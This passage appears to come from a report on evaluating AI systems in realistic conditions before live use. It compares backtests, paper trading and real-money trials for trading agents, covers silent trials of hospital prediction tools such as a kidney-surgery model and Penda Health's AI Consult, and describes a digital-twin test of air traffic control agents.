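Delay matters too, because the price can move between a decision and the trade. In a simple backtest, the agent trades at the price it saw. In Yu and colleagues' paper-trading stage, the average delay was 19 seconds for conventional machine-learning methods, 187 seconds for language models, and 523 seconds for agents that add memory and other components to a language model.

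The broker Interactive Brokers explains in *I Received an Execution in my Paper Trader Account* that a paper account has to simulate the exchange as well as the market. In *Demo Mode for SPOT Trading*, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance tells users not to assume that a strategy that works in its simulator will work live.

### The order's own effect on the price

A large purchase uses up the cheapest offers, and traders who notice the demand may raise their prices. This is market impact, and Alpaca lists it among the things its simulator leaves out. Researchers estimate it with a square-root rule, which *Anomalous price impact and the critical nature of liquidity in financial markets* (2011) gives in this form:

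price change ≈ Y × σ × √(Q / V)

σ is the daily volatility, roughly the size of a typical day's price movement. Q is the total size of the order, V is the whole market's daily trading volume, and Y is a constant of about 1.

If an agent buys $100,000 of a coin with a daily volatility of 2% and a daily volume of $10 million, its order is 1% of the volume. The square root of 0.01 is 0.1, so the purchase raises the price by about 2% × 0.1, or 0.2%. A paper account records this price impact as zero.

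The agent pays less than the full 0.2% extra on average, because the coins it buys first are cheaper. *A million metaorder analysis of market impact on the Bitcoin* (Donier and Bonart, 2014) found that the price follows the square-root curve during an order as well as at its end. The average extra cost is then two-thirds of the final rise, about 0.13%, or $133. If the price has settled back before the agent sells, the sale costs about as much again. Thirty such round trips would cost about 8% of the sum traded, and none of that cost would appear in the paper account.

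Splitting the purchase into small orders doesn't avoid the cost, because Q is the total size of all the orders that belong to one trading decision. Trading less reduces the cost, but an order a quarter of the size still moves the price half as far.

The evidence for the rule is strong. Sato and Kanazawa (2024), in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, confirmed it with eight years of data from every trading account for all liquid stocks on the Tokyo Stock Exchange. Donier and Bonart's Bitcoin data covered more than a million large orders. *Co-impact* (2018) reports that the rule works relatively well for orders between about 0.1% and 10% of daily volume, a range that includes the example.

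The constant is less certain. *The Inelastic Market Hypothesis* (2021) puts it at about 0.5 for US stocks, while *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (Vasaikar, 2026) estimates 0.69 for Apple shares, or 0.34 after correcting for bias. With those constants, the price in the example would rise between 0.07% and 0.14%, so 0.2% is only a rough guide. Researchers also disagree about why the rule holds. For instance, *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law* (2026) disputes an explanation that treats an order's average effect as about as large as the price's random movement.

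*LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) assumed that its simulated trades in shares such as Nvidia would have a negligible effect on prices. That is reasonable for a small account, but such a test can't show how much money a method could trade profitably. A method that earns 0.1% per trade with $1,000 could lose money on every trade with $100,000.

A simulation can also charge the agent for the effect its orders would have on prices. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) increases the cost of each simulated trade by daily volatility times the square root of the order's share of daily volume, and rejects orders above 1% of volume. But the agent's orders still don't change the recorded prices that follow, and no other trader learns to anticipate those orders.

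### From the prices of 2025 to those of 2026

Yu and colleagues began with 32 methods for trading ten large cryptocurrencies. Twenty-four used conventional machine learning to predict returns from 52 numerical indicators, then bought the coins with the best predictions. Two had learned a trading policy by reinforcement learning, which rewards a program for good results. Three used a language model directly, and three were agents that added components such as a memory or a team of simulated analysts to a language model. The researchers trained the machine-learning methods on prices from 2021 to 2023, chose each method's settings by its results on 2024 data and tested it on 2025 data.

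Someone who held Bitcoin throughout 2025 lost 7.6%. In the backtest, 23 of the 24 machine-learning methods made money, and the best, GATs, gained 71.7%. None of the other eight methods made a profit. Qwen, a language model from Alibaba, lost the most, at 68.6%.

The researchers then paper-traded 14 of the better methods from each category on the exchange OKX from 4 June to 21 September 2026. Bitcoin rose 30.4% over that period, and the ranking of the two groups reversed. The researchers also ran a backtest over the same dates, which can be used to look for the cause of the reversal.

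| Methods advanced to paper trading | Backtest, 2025 | Backtest, June–September 2026 | Paper trading, June–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning: profitable | 8 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Machine learning: median return | 36% | −17% | −10% |
| Other methods: profitable | 0 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Other methods: median return | About −30% | 9% | 13% |

The reversal already appears in the middle column, so paper trading didn't cause it. Most of it came with the change of dates. A rank correlation is 1 when two lists are in the same order and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. For the 14 methods, it is 0.96 between the backtest and paper trading over the same dates, but −0.48 between the 2025 backtest and paper trading. A reviewer who had used the 2025 results to choose among these methods would have done worse than by choosing at random.

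The rules also changed for two of the language models. In the 2025 backtest, Qwen and DeepSeek traded with tenfold leverage, so they could hold positions worth ten times the money they put up. In paper trading, their leverage was twofold and a position in any one coin could not exceed 15% of the account. Some of their improvement may therefore come from the tighter limits.

Over matched dates, a method's return differed between backtest and paper trading by 6.25 percentage points on average. Ten of the 14 methods did better in paper trading, so the backtest did not generally overstate returns. Qwen had by far the largest gap, gaining 11.4% in the backtest and 37.8% in paper trading. Without Qwen, the average gap falls to 4.7 points.

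A gap of that size can still change a decision. XGBoost, a machine-learning method, beat Bitcoin in the backtest but trailed it in paper trading, while Qwen did the opposite. FinMem, an agent with a layered memory, lost 6.6% in the backtest and gained 5.3% in paper trading.

Some of these differences may have little to do with how orders fill, because a language model can make different choices each time it sees the same prices. Wang found that two runs of the same model, differing only in their random seed, ended 5.2 points apart on average. Yu and colleagues averaged three backtests for each language-model method but report no repeats of the paper-trading runs, so Qwen's 26-point gap could include a good deal of luck. The size of a method's gap was also almost uncorrelated with its delay (0.05) and with the difference between the price it intended and the price it got (−0.15).

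### Four methods with real money

On 24 August, the researchers allocated real money to the four methods with the highest alpha in paper trading up to that point. Alpha is the part of a return that exposure to the market doesn't account for. If a method's value tends to move half as much as Bitcoin's and Bitcoin gains 10%, the market accounts for 5 percentage points of the method's return. If the method gained 7%, its alpha would be 2 percentage points, ignoring interest on cash.

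The live test ran until 21 September, beside the paper accounts. The table gives the returns for those four weeks.

| Method | Backtest | Paper trading | Real money |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM (machine learning) | −2.3% | −0.5% | −0.3% |
| TRA (machine learning) | −9.2% | −10.8% | −14.7% |
| XGBoost (machine learning) | −3.6% | 0.3% | −0.8% |
| Qwen (language model) | 6.2% | 10.1% | 3.7% |
| Holding Bitcoin | 11.6% | 11.6% | 11.6% |

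In the four weeks after 23 August, only Qwen made money with real funds, and none of the four kept up with Bitcoin. All four also did worse than Bitcoin in paper trading over the same weeks. Results for the whole paper stage imply that LSTM, XGBoost and Qwen had been between 8 and 18 points ahead of Bitcoin by 23 August.

Paper trading estimated the live results better than the backtest did, but how much better depended on the measure. The average gap in alpha was 58.85 points between backtest and live trading, and 28.51 points between paper and live trading. For the plain return, the gap was only slightly smaller with paper trading, at 2.9 points compared with 3.2 for the backtest.

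The alpha figures are evidently yearly rates, since TRA lost 15% in four weeks and has an alpha of −284%. Over four weeks, the two gaps are roughly 4.5 and 2 points. TRA accounts for more than half of the larger gap. For Qwen, the backtest's alpha was 27 points away from the live result, while the paper account's was 44 points away. The comparison includes only four methods, so replacing one could change the conclusion.

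The clearest change was in the difference between intended and actual price, which averaged 0.31 in paper trading and 1.86 with real money, about six times as much. The average delay rose only from 39 to 47 seconds. The text of the study gives the price differences in per cent, but the table of live results gives them in parts per thousand. Parts per thousand is more plausible, because a live difference of 1.86% per trade would be very large for such widely traded coins, and it would make the figure 0.19%. LSTM had the largest difference, 2.63, yet its live return was within 0.2 points of its paper return.

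Yu and colleagues consider these price differences a plausible cause of the remaining gap between paper and live trading. But the paper-trading figures appear to cover the whole period from June, so some of the sixfold rise could come from comparing different weeks.

Four weeks is too short to judge whether any of these methods has skill, because Bitcoin's volatility during the test was about 41% a year, which makes a typical four-week movement around 11%. This is less of a problem when comparing the stages, since they all faced the same market, but that comparison still rests on one month at one exchange.

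### The best of many

GATs and TCN, the two methods with the highest returns in 2025, then lost 9% and 33% in paper trading while Bitcoin rose 30%. Part of such a fall is regression to the mean, because the best of many tested methods usually owes some of its result to luck. The same effect applies to the τ-bench tasks that researchers chose for their extreme scores.

The size of the effect can be estimated with the Sharpe ratio, a method's return above interest divided by its volatility. Over one year, luck alone moves this ratio up or down by about 1. If 32 methods had no skill and their results were independent, the best would have a Sharpe ratio of about 2.1 on average. TCN had the highest ratio in the 2025 backtest, at 1.62. Many of the 32 methods used the same indicators and could profit from the same coins, so they may have amounted to only about ten independent attempts. With ten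 attempts, the best would still reach about 1.5 on average by luck.

*Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two corrections. The deflated Sharpe ratio compares the winner's score with the best score expected from luck alone in that many attempts, and adjusts for the length of the test and for returns that aren't normally distributed. The probability of backtest overfitting is how often the best configuration in one part of the data falls below the median in another. If no configuration had any skill, this would happen about half the time.

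Both calculations need a record of everything the developer tried. Xu and colleagues give the example of four prompts and three memory settings, which make 12 configurations. A developer who runs each five times has 60 results. Picking the configuration with the best average means choosing among 12 averages, while picking the best single run means choosing among 60 results, so the winner is more likely to reflect luck. Repeated runs show how much a configuration's results vary, but they don't correct for the choice between configurations.

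Xu and colleagues found no correction of this kind in 18 published studies of language models in trading. FinMem's attitude to risk was chosen because it gave the highest return in the test period itself. Of ten studies that used real market prices and gave full dates, eight had no continuous test as long as a year. The 18 papers are not a random sample, and poor reporting doesn't prove that a result is wrong, but a reviewer could not tell from these papers how much of a return was luck.

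Paper trading a method after choosing it removes this bias, because the new prices played no part in the choice. Here, however, the developer then paper traded 14 methods and picked the best four, which brought the bias back. The developer chose those four partly on their results up to 23 August, so only the later weeks are a fair test.

### Models that remember the market

A language model may have already read about the prices a developer tests it on. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, how individual US stocks had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any market data. Its guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual movements. It got the direction right 75% of the time, while always choosing the more common direction would have been right 53% of the time. For periods after its training data ended, the correlation fell to 0.25, which could be due to chance.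 For 2022, the correlation was 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.06 for a small Llama model.

Hiding the names and dates is a partial defence. Wang ran each backtest both with real names and with aliases such as S01, prices rescaled to start at 100 and company names masked in the news. With real names, the agents earned 1.3 points more on average, mainly because they held more stock. GPT-5.6 Luna's forecasts were no better with real names. The model had retained information about 2022, but there was no sign that it used this information to pick stocks, though an agent with a different prompt might.

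The language models in the cryptocurrency study did poorly despite anything they remembered from training. Qwen 3.6 Max Preview had the worst backtest for 2025, even though it may well have seen text about that year's markets in training.

Errors in the test program can also reveal the future to the agent. Suppose a company publishes good results at 16:05, five minutes after the stock market closes. A backtest that matches news to prices by date lets the agent read the headline and still buy at the 16:00 price. Wang tested a simple rule that bought shares after good company results and bet against them after bad ones. The rule earned 0.32% per trade when news was matched by date, but lost 0.07% when the program released each headline at its true time and traded at the next opening price.

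Developers can check for this by replacing all prices and headlines after a chosen day with random ones and replaying the agent's recorded decisions. If anything the agent saw up to that day changes, later information has leaked into it. The chosen day must be one on which the agent makes a decision. Wang's original check used days at fixed points in each period and missed three of four kinds of planted leak in the 2026 data. It caught all four when the days were moved to decision days.

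With fair timing, the trading agents showed little sign of skill. Wang ran six models through three periods of US stock prices, and none of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha. The agents' trades did no better than trades in a random stock from the same industry on the same day. Paper trading avoids both memory and leaked news, but the developer can't rerun last month with a new model or test how the agent would have handled the 2020 crash.

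### Alpha Arena

In autumn 2025, the company Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each in real money to trade cryptocurrencies for just over two weeks. All the models in the contest, called Alpha Arena, received the same prompts. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* gives the final results.

| Model | Profit or loss on $10,000 |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | +$2,232 |
| DeepSeek | +$489 |
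| Claude Sonnet | −$3,081 |
| Grok | −$4,531 |
| Gemini | −$5,671 |
| ChatGPT | −$6,267 |

Together the models lost 28% of their money. Qwen3 Max paid $1,654 in fees, and Gemini paid $1,331 over 238 trades. Nof1 reported that in early runs, agents traded so often that fees erased their small gains. A rehearsal could have revealed this problem, because a paper account can apply the exchange's published fees exactly.

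The results can't show how well a rehearsal would have predicted the outcome, because no paper accounts with the same models, prompts and dates are available for comparison. Without them, we can't tell whether the losses came from poor decisions, unfavourable fills or an unlucky fortnight. The end date also mattered a great deal. On 27 October, about a week before the finish, Qwen3 Max and DeepSeek had both doubled their money.

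A later contest produced a different ranking. In HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* (2026), ten models traded currencies and other assets at live prices for six weeks, each starting with $100,000. Qwen3.5 Plus gained 9.9%, while DeepSeek V3.2 came last, losing 15.1%. The school didn't specify in its announcement whether the money was real.

A Qwen model therefore led both contests and was the only method to make money in the live stage of the cryptocurrency study. This is a weak reason to trust the next Qwen model, because the three results came from different versions, each tested live for only a few weeks, and the version in the cryptocurrency study had lost more than two-thirds of its money in the 2025 backtest.

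### What European rules require

European Union law mainly covers how a trading algorithm behaves and doesn't require a firm to show that the algorithm will make money. Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589, which supplements the MiFID II directive on financial markets, requires investment firms to test an algorithm before they first use it and before any substantial update. The tests must establish that the algorithm doesn't act in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly trading, and that it keeps working in stressed markets. The firm must test in an environment separate from its live trading and check that the algorithm works correctly with the exchange's systems. A person designated by senior management must then authorise its use.

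The regulation also requires a controlled start. Before deployment, the firm must set limits on how many financial instruments the algorithm trades, the price, value and number of its orders, the positions it can take, and how many trading venues it uses. These rules cover instruments such as shares and derivatives, so most direct trading in coins like Bitcoin falls outside them.

A limit on the value of orders protects the firm and the market, but it also keeps market impact small during the first weeks of live trading. If the algorithm later places orders 100 times as large, they should move the price ten times as far under the square-root rule.

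## Hospitals: prediction tools run silently on real patients

A silent trial, the medical version of shadow mode, is a natural way for a hospital to test a prediction tool, because a prediction needs no response from anyone and the patient's record later shows what happened. In simulated trading, by contrast, the tester has to guess whether a pretend order would have found a seller.

Staff examine each patient and fill in the record as usual. The tool receives the data it would have in live use, at the same moment. The timing is important because a record that looks complete in an archive may have lacked a test result when the prediction was due. The tool stores its prediction where clinicians will not see it, so they choose a treatment without it. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* (2026) specifies that the output must not enter the medical record. Weeks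 or months later, researchers match each prediction with the patient's outcome and count how often the tool was right.

### A kidney model that flagged every scan

Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022), in *The silent trial*, describe a test of their model at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children (SickKids). The model used ultrasound images to estimate the chance that an infant with hydronephrosis would need surgery. Hydronephrosis is a swelling of the kidney that occurs when urine doesn't drain properly. Some children recover without treatment, while others need an operation. To find out which, doctors usually repeat ultrasound scans every three to six months for several years, and may add tests that involve radiation or a catheter.

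The developers had 1,643 kidney scans from 294 children and used a random 20% for testing. The model had an AUROC of 0.90 on the test set. AUROC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen positive case, here a kidney that needed surgery, than to a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

From August to December 2020, a separate research team ran the model on new scans from clinic visits and later collected the decisions about surgery. The AUROC was 0.50. The model flagged all 523 scans, including 387 of kidneys that didn't need an operation. Sensitivity, the share of positive cases a model catches, rose from 92% to 100%, so a team that checked only that measure would have thought the model had improved.

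Kwong and colleagues looked for dataset drift, meaning differences between the data a model learned from and the data it now receives. The new patients were younger, at 35 weeks on average compared with 61, and more of their obstructed kidneys were on the right side (42% compared with 36%). Giving the model each child's age and the side of the kidney hardly helped. The team then noticed that the original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs, formats that can store slightly different values for the same picture. When the team converted the new images to JPEG, most of the lost accuracy returned.

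| Version of the model | Tested on | AUROC | Surgical cases caught | Other cases correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Held-back scans | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| Original | First silent trial | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| With age and side added | First silent trial | 0.51 | 100% | 0% |
| With age, side and JPEG images | First silent trial | 0.85 | 98% | 32% |
| The same, retrained on both sets of scans | Second silent trial | 0.91 | 97% | 54% |

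The held-back scans could not have exposed this fault, because they came from the same collection as the training scans. The 0.85 is not a fair estimate of the repaired model's accuracy either, because the team measured it on the scans they had used to find the repair. They therefore needed the second silent trial, on 711 new scans from 202 children.

Even in the second trial, the model would have flagged 73 of the 75 scans of kidneys that surgeons operated on, but also about 290 scans of kidneys that they didn't, so only about one flag in five was correct. Whether such a model would spare children invasive tests depends on how doctors respond to a flag, which the trial didn't test.

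### Few shared rules

Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) summarises an international review of silent trials. The reviewers found no formal guidelines for running them and large differences in what the trials measured. Some trials reported statistics that were of no use to clinicians, and others did not describe how the model performed in a clinical setting. The kidney model shows why the choice of statistic matters. After the change of file format, its AUROC in the first silent trial was close to the original figure, but the share of healthy cases it correctly cleared fell from 69% to 32%.

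Subgroup results can also be less informative than they look. Kwong and colleagues report that the final model caught all the surgical cases among girls, but the second trial had only six such scans. A model that misses a quarter of girls' surgical cases in the long run would still have an 18% chance of catching all six.

In *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) searched for studies that evaluated medical AI after its development and included only 18, few of which were silent trials. Accuracy doesn't always fall in such trials. In one they describe, a tool for blood cultures (tests for bacteria in the blood) remained stable while conditions at the hospital changed. They conclude that a silent trial can show how a tool behaves in real time at one site, but not how clinicians and the tool will work together.

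A result from one hospital may not apply at another, which might save its scans in a different format. In *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) therefore argue for local evaluation. Their project, CANAIRI, is now developing guidance for silent trials, and McCradden would like hospitals to be required to run one before adopting a tool.

### When good care makes a warning look false

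In the kidney trial, a kidney counted as obstructed if a surgeon operated on it. Kwong and colleagues acknowledge that the decision to operate can vary with the family's wishes, the surgeon's judgement and changes in guidelines. If the model had correctly flagged a harmful blockage that the surgeon missed, the trial would have recorded a false alarm. The measured accuracy therefore depends partly on how often the model's predictions matched the decisions of the hospital's surgeons.

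Treatment can also prevent the event a tool predicts. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) gives the example of a model that predicts whether patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, will develop dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. Clinicians respond to a warning with fluids and a steroid, and the patient's blood pressure stays up. The record then shows a warning but no event, so a simple comparison of warnings with outcomes counts the warning as wrong.

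Running a tool silently doesn't remove this problem, because staff also notice sick patients without it. Suppose a silent tool flags 100 patients, 60 of whom would deteriorate without prompt treatment. Nurses spot 40 of the 60 themselves, and treatment prevents deterioration in 30 of those. The records then show only 30 deteriorations among the 100 flagged patients, so half of the tool's 60 correct warnings look false, and better usual care would make even more of them look false.

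Many hospitals already use simpler early warning systems, which have the same effect. In *The early warning paradox* (2025), Logan Ellis, Palmer and colleagues used data from King's College Hospital in London to show that evaluating a new system without accounting for the existing one can give paradoxical results. The size of the effect depends partly on how well the treatment works. In *An empirical study on KDIGO-defined acute kidney injury prediction* (2024), the false-alarm rate of a model for intensive-care patients was only 2.1% higher among those who had received fluids or a diuretic. Both treatments reduced the risk of kidney injury only slightly.

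The distortion can grow once a tool goes live and clinicians start treating the patients it flags. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (2026) demonstrates this with a published model and old patient records. In the simulation, some flagged patients who had gone untreated received a simulated treatment that prevented some of the bad outcomes. As treatment became more frequent and more effective, the model's measured AUROC fell significantly, although its predictions had not changed. A hospital that compared live accuracy with accuracy in the silent trial could therefore mistake a useful tool for a failing one, and retrain or abandon it.

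One partial solution is to have doctors judge each warning from what the record contained at the time. Another is to show the warnings to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians, hide them from the rest, and compare the outcomes of the two groups' patients.

### The same alerts, shown and hidden

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, used both approaches in 2025. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's supervised internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, used GPT-4o to check the electronic record whenever an officer finished a section, such as the diagnosis or the prescription. It returned green for no concerns, yellow for moderate ones and red for serious ones. A red alert opened a window that the officer had to acknowledge but could disregard.

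*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that Penda randomly gave half of the officers in each clinic access to AI Consult from 30 January to 18 April. For the other half, the tool ran in shadow mode and only logged its alerts. The comparison included 57 officers with access and 49 without, and nearly 40,000 visits.

Without a group whose alerts are hidden from clinicians, researchers may have to compare patients whose clinicians responded quickly to an alert with those whose clinicians didn't. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026) describes a sepsis study that found death rates 18.7% lower among patients whose alerts were confirmed by clinicians within three hours. Clinicians may respond faster when a patient is obviously ill or the ward is well staffed, and both also affect survival.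 Penda avoided this bias in its main comparison by choosing at random who saw the alerts.

| | Alerts shown | Alerts hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Visits ending with an unresolved red alert, first weeks | 35–40% | 35–40% |
| Visits ending with an unresolved red alert, later | 20% | 40% |
| Visits in which the first check of any section was red | 45%, falling to 35% | 45–50% throughout |
| Median time with the clinician | 16.4 minutes | 13.0 minutes |
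| Patients not feeling better about a week later | 3.8% | 4.3% |

In the first weeks, showing the alerts barely changed how many visits ended in red. A silent trial would have counted the same alerts but not shown that officers would leave them unresolved.

Penda's staff then watched officers use the tool and found that its responses had slowed as more people used it at once. Engineers cut the average wait to under three seconds. Managers and colleagues also coached the officers and showed each one how they ranked on unresolved red alerts. A silent run at full scale could have recorded the slow responses, but it would not have shown that some officers wrote up their notes late, when the patient might already have gone to collect the medicine.

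The share of visits that ended in red is an imperfect measure because the model that raised the alert was also used to judge whether the officer had resolved it. Penda and OpenAI therefore had 108 doctors rate 5,666 visits without knowing which officers could see the alerts. In the first month, a trial period, officers with access made only 6% fewer diagnostic errors and 4% fewer treatment errors than those without, differences small enough to be due to chance. From March, the reductions were 16% and 13%, and the latter amounts to about one fewer treatment error for every 14 visits.

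The alerts identified weaker care. Doctors found treatment errors in 68% of the visits where the final treatment check was red and in 34% of those where it was green, so the tool missed many of the errors the doctors saw.

Some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. The doctors who rated the visits saw only the written record, and by the end of the study a typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. Two doctors rating the same visit agreed only modestly better than chance on whether it contained an error. Since they didn't know which group a visit came from, their disagreement is more likely to have hidden a difference than to have created one. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

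A silent trial also cannot reproduce the longer notes. Once officers write more in response to the tool's alerts, it receives fuller records than it did in shadow mode. Officers who saw the alerts learned to avoid some of them, as the fall in first checks from 45% to 35% suggests. Among visits with at least one red diagnosis alert, Korom and colleagues found 31.5% fewer diagnostic errors in the group whose officers could see the alerts. But the visits that still triggered an alert in that group may have differed from those in the hidden group, because officers had learned to prevent the easier alerts.

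### Warnings that nobody saw

Staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the study, five of them about patients of officers without access. In three of those five, reviewers judged that a hidden red alert might have prevented the mistake if someone had seen and acted on it. One of the patients, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, died. The tool had logged several red alerts recommending closer examination of the heart and lungs.

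A red alert before a death is weak evidence by itself, since 40% of visits in the hidden group ended with a red alert. In this case the advice matched the problem, but the reviewers knew how the case had ended. Patients in a silent trial get the care they would have had anyway, and the alerts might be no better than guesses, as in the first kidney trial. Still, researchers should decide beforehand whether anyone will read the alerts in time to intervene. If someone does, the trial is no longer silent for that patient.

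Showing an alert doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it. In the group with access to the tool, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after the tool had recommended oxygen. This happened early in the first month, when red alerts did not appear reliably, and Penda could not establish whether the officer had seen them.

### Too little reliance and too much

*AI as an intervention* (2025) argues that developers should judge a medical tool by whether patients do better, which a silent tool cannot affect. Korom and colleagues found no significant difference in how patients felt. In a later, larger test of patients' health at Penda's clinics between April and July 2025, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 officers to work with AI Consult or with the tool switched off, and followed 9,347 patients for 14 days (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system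 in primary care*). They counted a treatment failure if, for example, a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency care or had received an inappropriate prescription.

Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it. After the researchers adjusted for differences between officers and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the data were compatible with anything from 45% lower to 8% higher. They had designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. Doctors again rated the diagnoses and treatment plans as better when officers had the tool.

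The trial also measured how officers responded to good advice. A panel of doctors reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered about 92% of them safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought the officer's decision was justified in only 28.4% of cases. Unlike in the earlier study, the researchers added no incentives to use the tool, which may be one reason officers left so much of its advice unused.

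Clinicians can also rely on a tool too much. The panel judged 42 of the 1,000 alerts unsafe or inappropriate. If officers had followed those as often as the rest, they would have acted on about 8 of them fully and another 24 partly. Researchers can count the bad alerts in a silent trial, but to estimate the harm they also need to know how often clinicians recognise them as bad. El Arab and colleagues describe a probable case of automation bias, in which a person accepts a machine's mistaken answer. They also describe a study of brain scans in which a language model's help made diagnoses more accurate on average but led readers to change some correct answers to wrong ones.

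## Air traffic control: an AI agent beside human controllers

Unlike hospital prediction tools, which don't act on patients, an air traffic controller gives pilots a series of instructions, each of which changes where the aircraft will be when the next is due. An agent that only watches real traffic never has to deal with the results of its own instructions.

Project Bluebird is a British research partnership between the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Exeter and NATS, the company that controls much of the UK's airspace. It originally aimed to build the world's first AI system to control airspace in live trials, according to CANSO's *Propelling the application of artificial intelligence in air traffic control*. The researchers later planned a more cautious test, in which an agent would direct digital copies of aircraft while human controllers directed the real ones.

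### A working copy of the airspace

A digital twin is a computer model that uses real data to keep matching a real operation. Bluebird's twin covers the airspace that the London Area Control Centre manages, from 19,500 to 66,000 feet. Karp and Iannotta reported in *Aerospace America* that NATS supplied records of ten million flights to develop the agents and calibrate the twin. Pepper, Keane and colleagues (2026) put the collection at over 20 million in *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace*.

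Controllers divide the airspace into sectors, and a user of the twin picks one or more for the agent to run. Outside those sectors, digital aircraft follow the paths of real ones, taken from old records or a live feed. Once an aircraft comes under the agent's control, a simulator calculates its movements. The agent can instruct it to turn, climb, descend, change speed or fly straight to a point on its route, and a simple pilot program carries out the instruction after a realistic delay.

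The simulator draws each aircraft's speed and rate of climb from the range seen in past flights, because controllers don't know exactly how heavy an aircraft is or how its pilot will fly it. The agent receives a wind forecast, but the simulated wind can differ from it. An agent trained without this uncertainty might learn to rely on aircraft doing exactly what it predicts.

For the live trial, flight data would leave the operations room through a one-way link, so the agent could not affect any real aircraft. If a controller turned a real aircraft left by 30 degrees while the agent left its digital copy on course, the two could be five nautical miles apart within two minutes. The agent would then have to manage the traffic its own decision produced.

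### The trainee controllers' exam

In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) first gave their agents the exams that NATS sets its trainees. New trainees take a five-month basic course with about 30 practice exercises in a fictional sector called Medway. The researchers recreated these exercises in the twin and kept the exam exercises back as a hidden test.

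The researchers tested two agents. Hawk follows rules that its developers based on interviews with experts. Falcon searches for efficient routes and heights for all the aircraft together.

Each agent did three 30-minute exercises while an instructor watched. The instructor graded four skills on a four-point scale, from "not achieved" to "fully achieved", and wrote a report explaining the grades. A certified assessor then considered all three reports and gave each skill a final grade. To pass, an agent needed a satisfactory final grade in all four skills. Trainees are also graded on radio communication and human factors, but the agents were not.

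| Skill | Falcon, January 2025 | Hawk, January 2025 | Hawk, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
| Controlling | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Planning | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Coordination (handing aircraft to the next sector as agreed) | Satisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |

The assessor's comments note that both agents always kept aircraft the required distance apart, at least five nautical miles sideways or 1,000 feet vertically. But the safety grades also reflect whether the agents made sure, as trainees must, that aircraft would stay apart if the controller gave no further instructions. For example, a controller can stop a climbing aircraft 1,000 feet below another until the way is clear. If the controller instead lets it climb through the other's height, expecting to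 turn it in time, a slow pilot or a blocked radio could cause a collision. The assessor counted six occasions on which Hawk failed to ensure separation in this way, and one unsafe instruction. A test that counted only actual losses of separation would have given both agents a perfect safety score.

Richard Cannon, who leads the research at NATS, said in CANSO's *Exploring the potential of AI* that the developers had to limit how far ahead one agent planned so that it could keep up with the exam in real time. The agent then struggled with long-term planning and teamwork, and failed the exam. Cannon blamed a lack of processing power rather than the agent's method. He didn't name the agent, but Falcon is more likely, since Hawk never plans beyond its next instruction.

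A simulation that paused while the agent planned would have missed this problem. More processing power might fix the planning, but not necessarily the safety grade. Even an efficient plan that is predicted to keep aircraft apart depends on those predictions being right.

Hawk's developers used the assessor's comments to revise its rules. In January, three aircraft missed the height agreed with the next sector. In August, every aircraft reached it, and the assessor noted that Hawk was moving aircraft into position early. Some of this improvement may be specific to the exam. Carvell and colleagues describe only three exam exercises, and if the August test reused them, the developers had already read detailed reports on how Hawk failed those exercises.

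The grades also depend partly on who gives them. Carvell and colleagues had at least seven instructors independently score each of 19 runs, some by human trainees and some by agents. The average rank correlation between instructors was 0.59, far better than chance, and instructors agreed as much about agents as about trainees. Still, one instructor's grade for a single run is a rough measure. Even a clear pass would have placed Hawk at the level of someone who has finished the first five months of training, well short of a licensed controller.

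### The live trial planned for 2026

Karp and Iannotta describe an earlier trial on recorded traffic, in which an agent handled the airspace between 20,000 and 30,000 feet over London while human controllers directed the sector above. The Turing Institute called the results promising. The controllers' comments helped correct the digital twin, for instance when a sector had the wrong shape.

The equipment for the live feed was due to be in place by Easter 2025. In January 2026, two papers from the project differed on the feed's progress. Pepper and colleagues described it as part of the twin, while Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*, wrote that the ability to handle live data was still in development and described a live shadow trial as an aim. In March, NATS announced two awards for the project without mentioning a live trial. In a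 November 2026 study, controllers again watched the agents in simulation.

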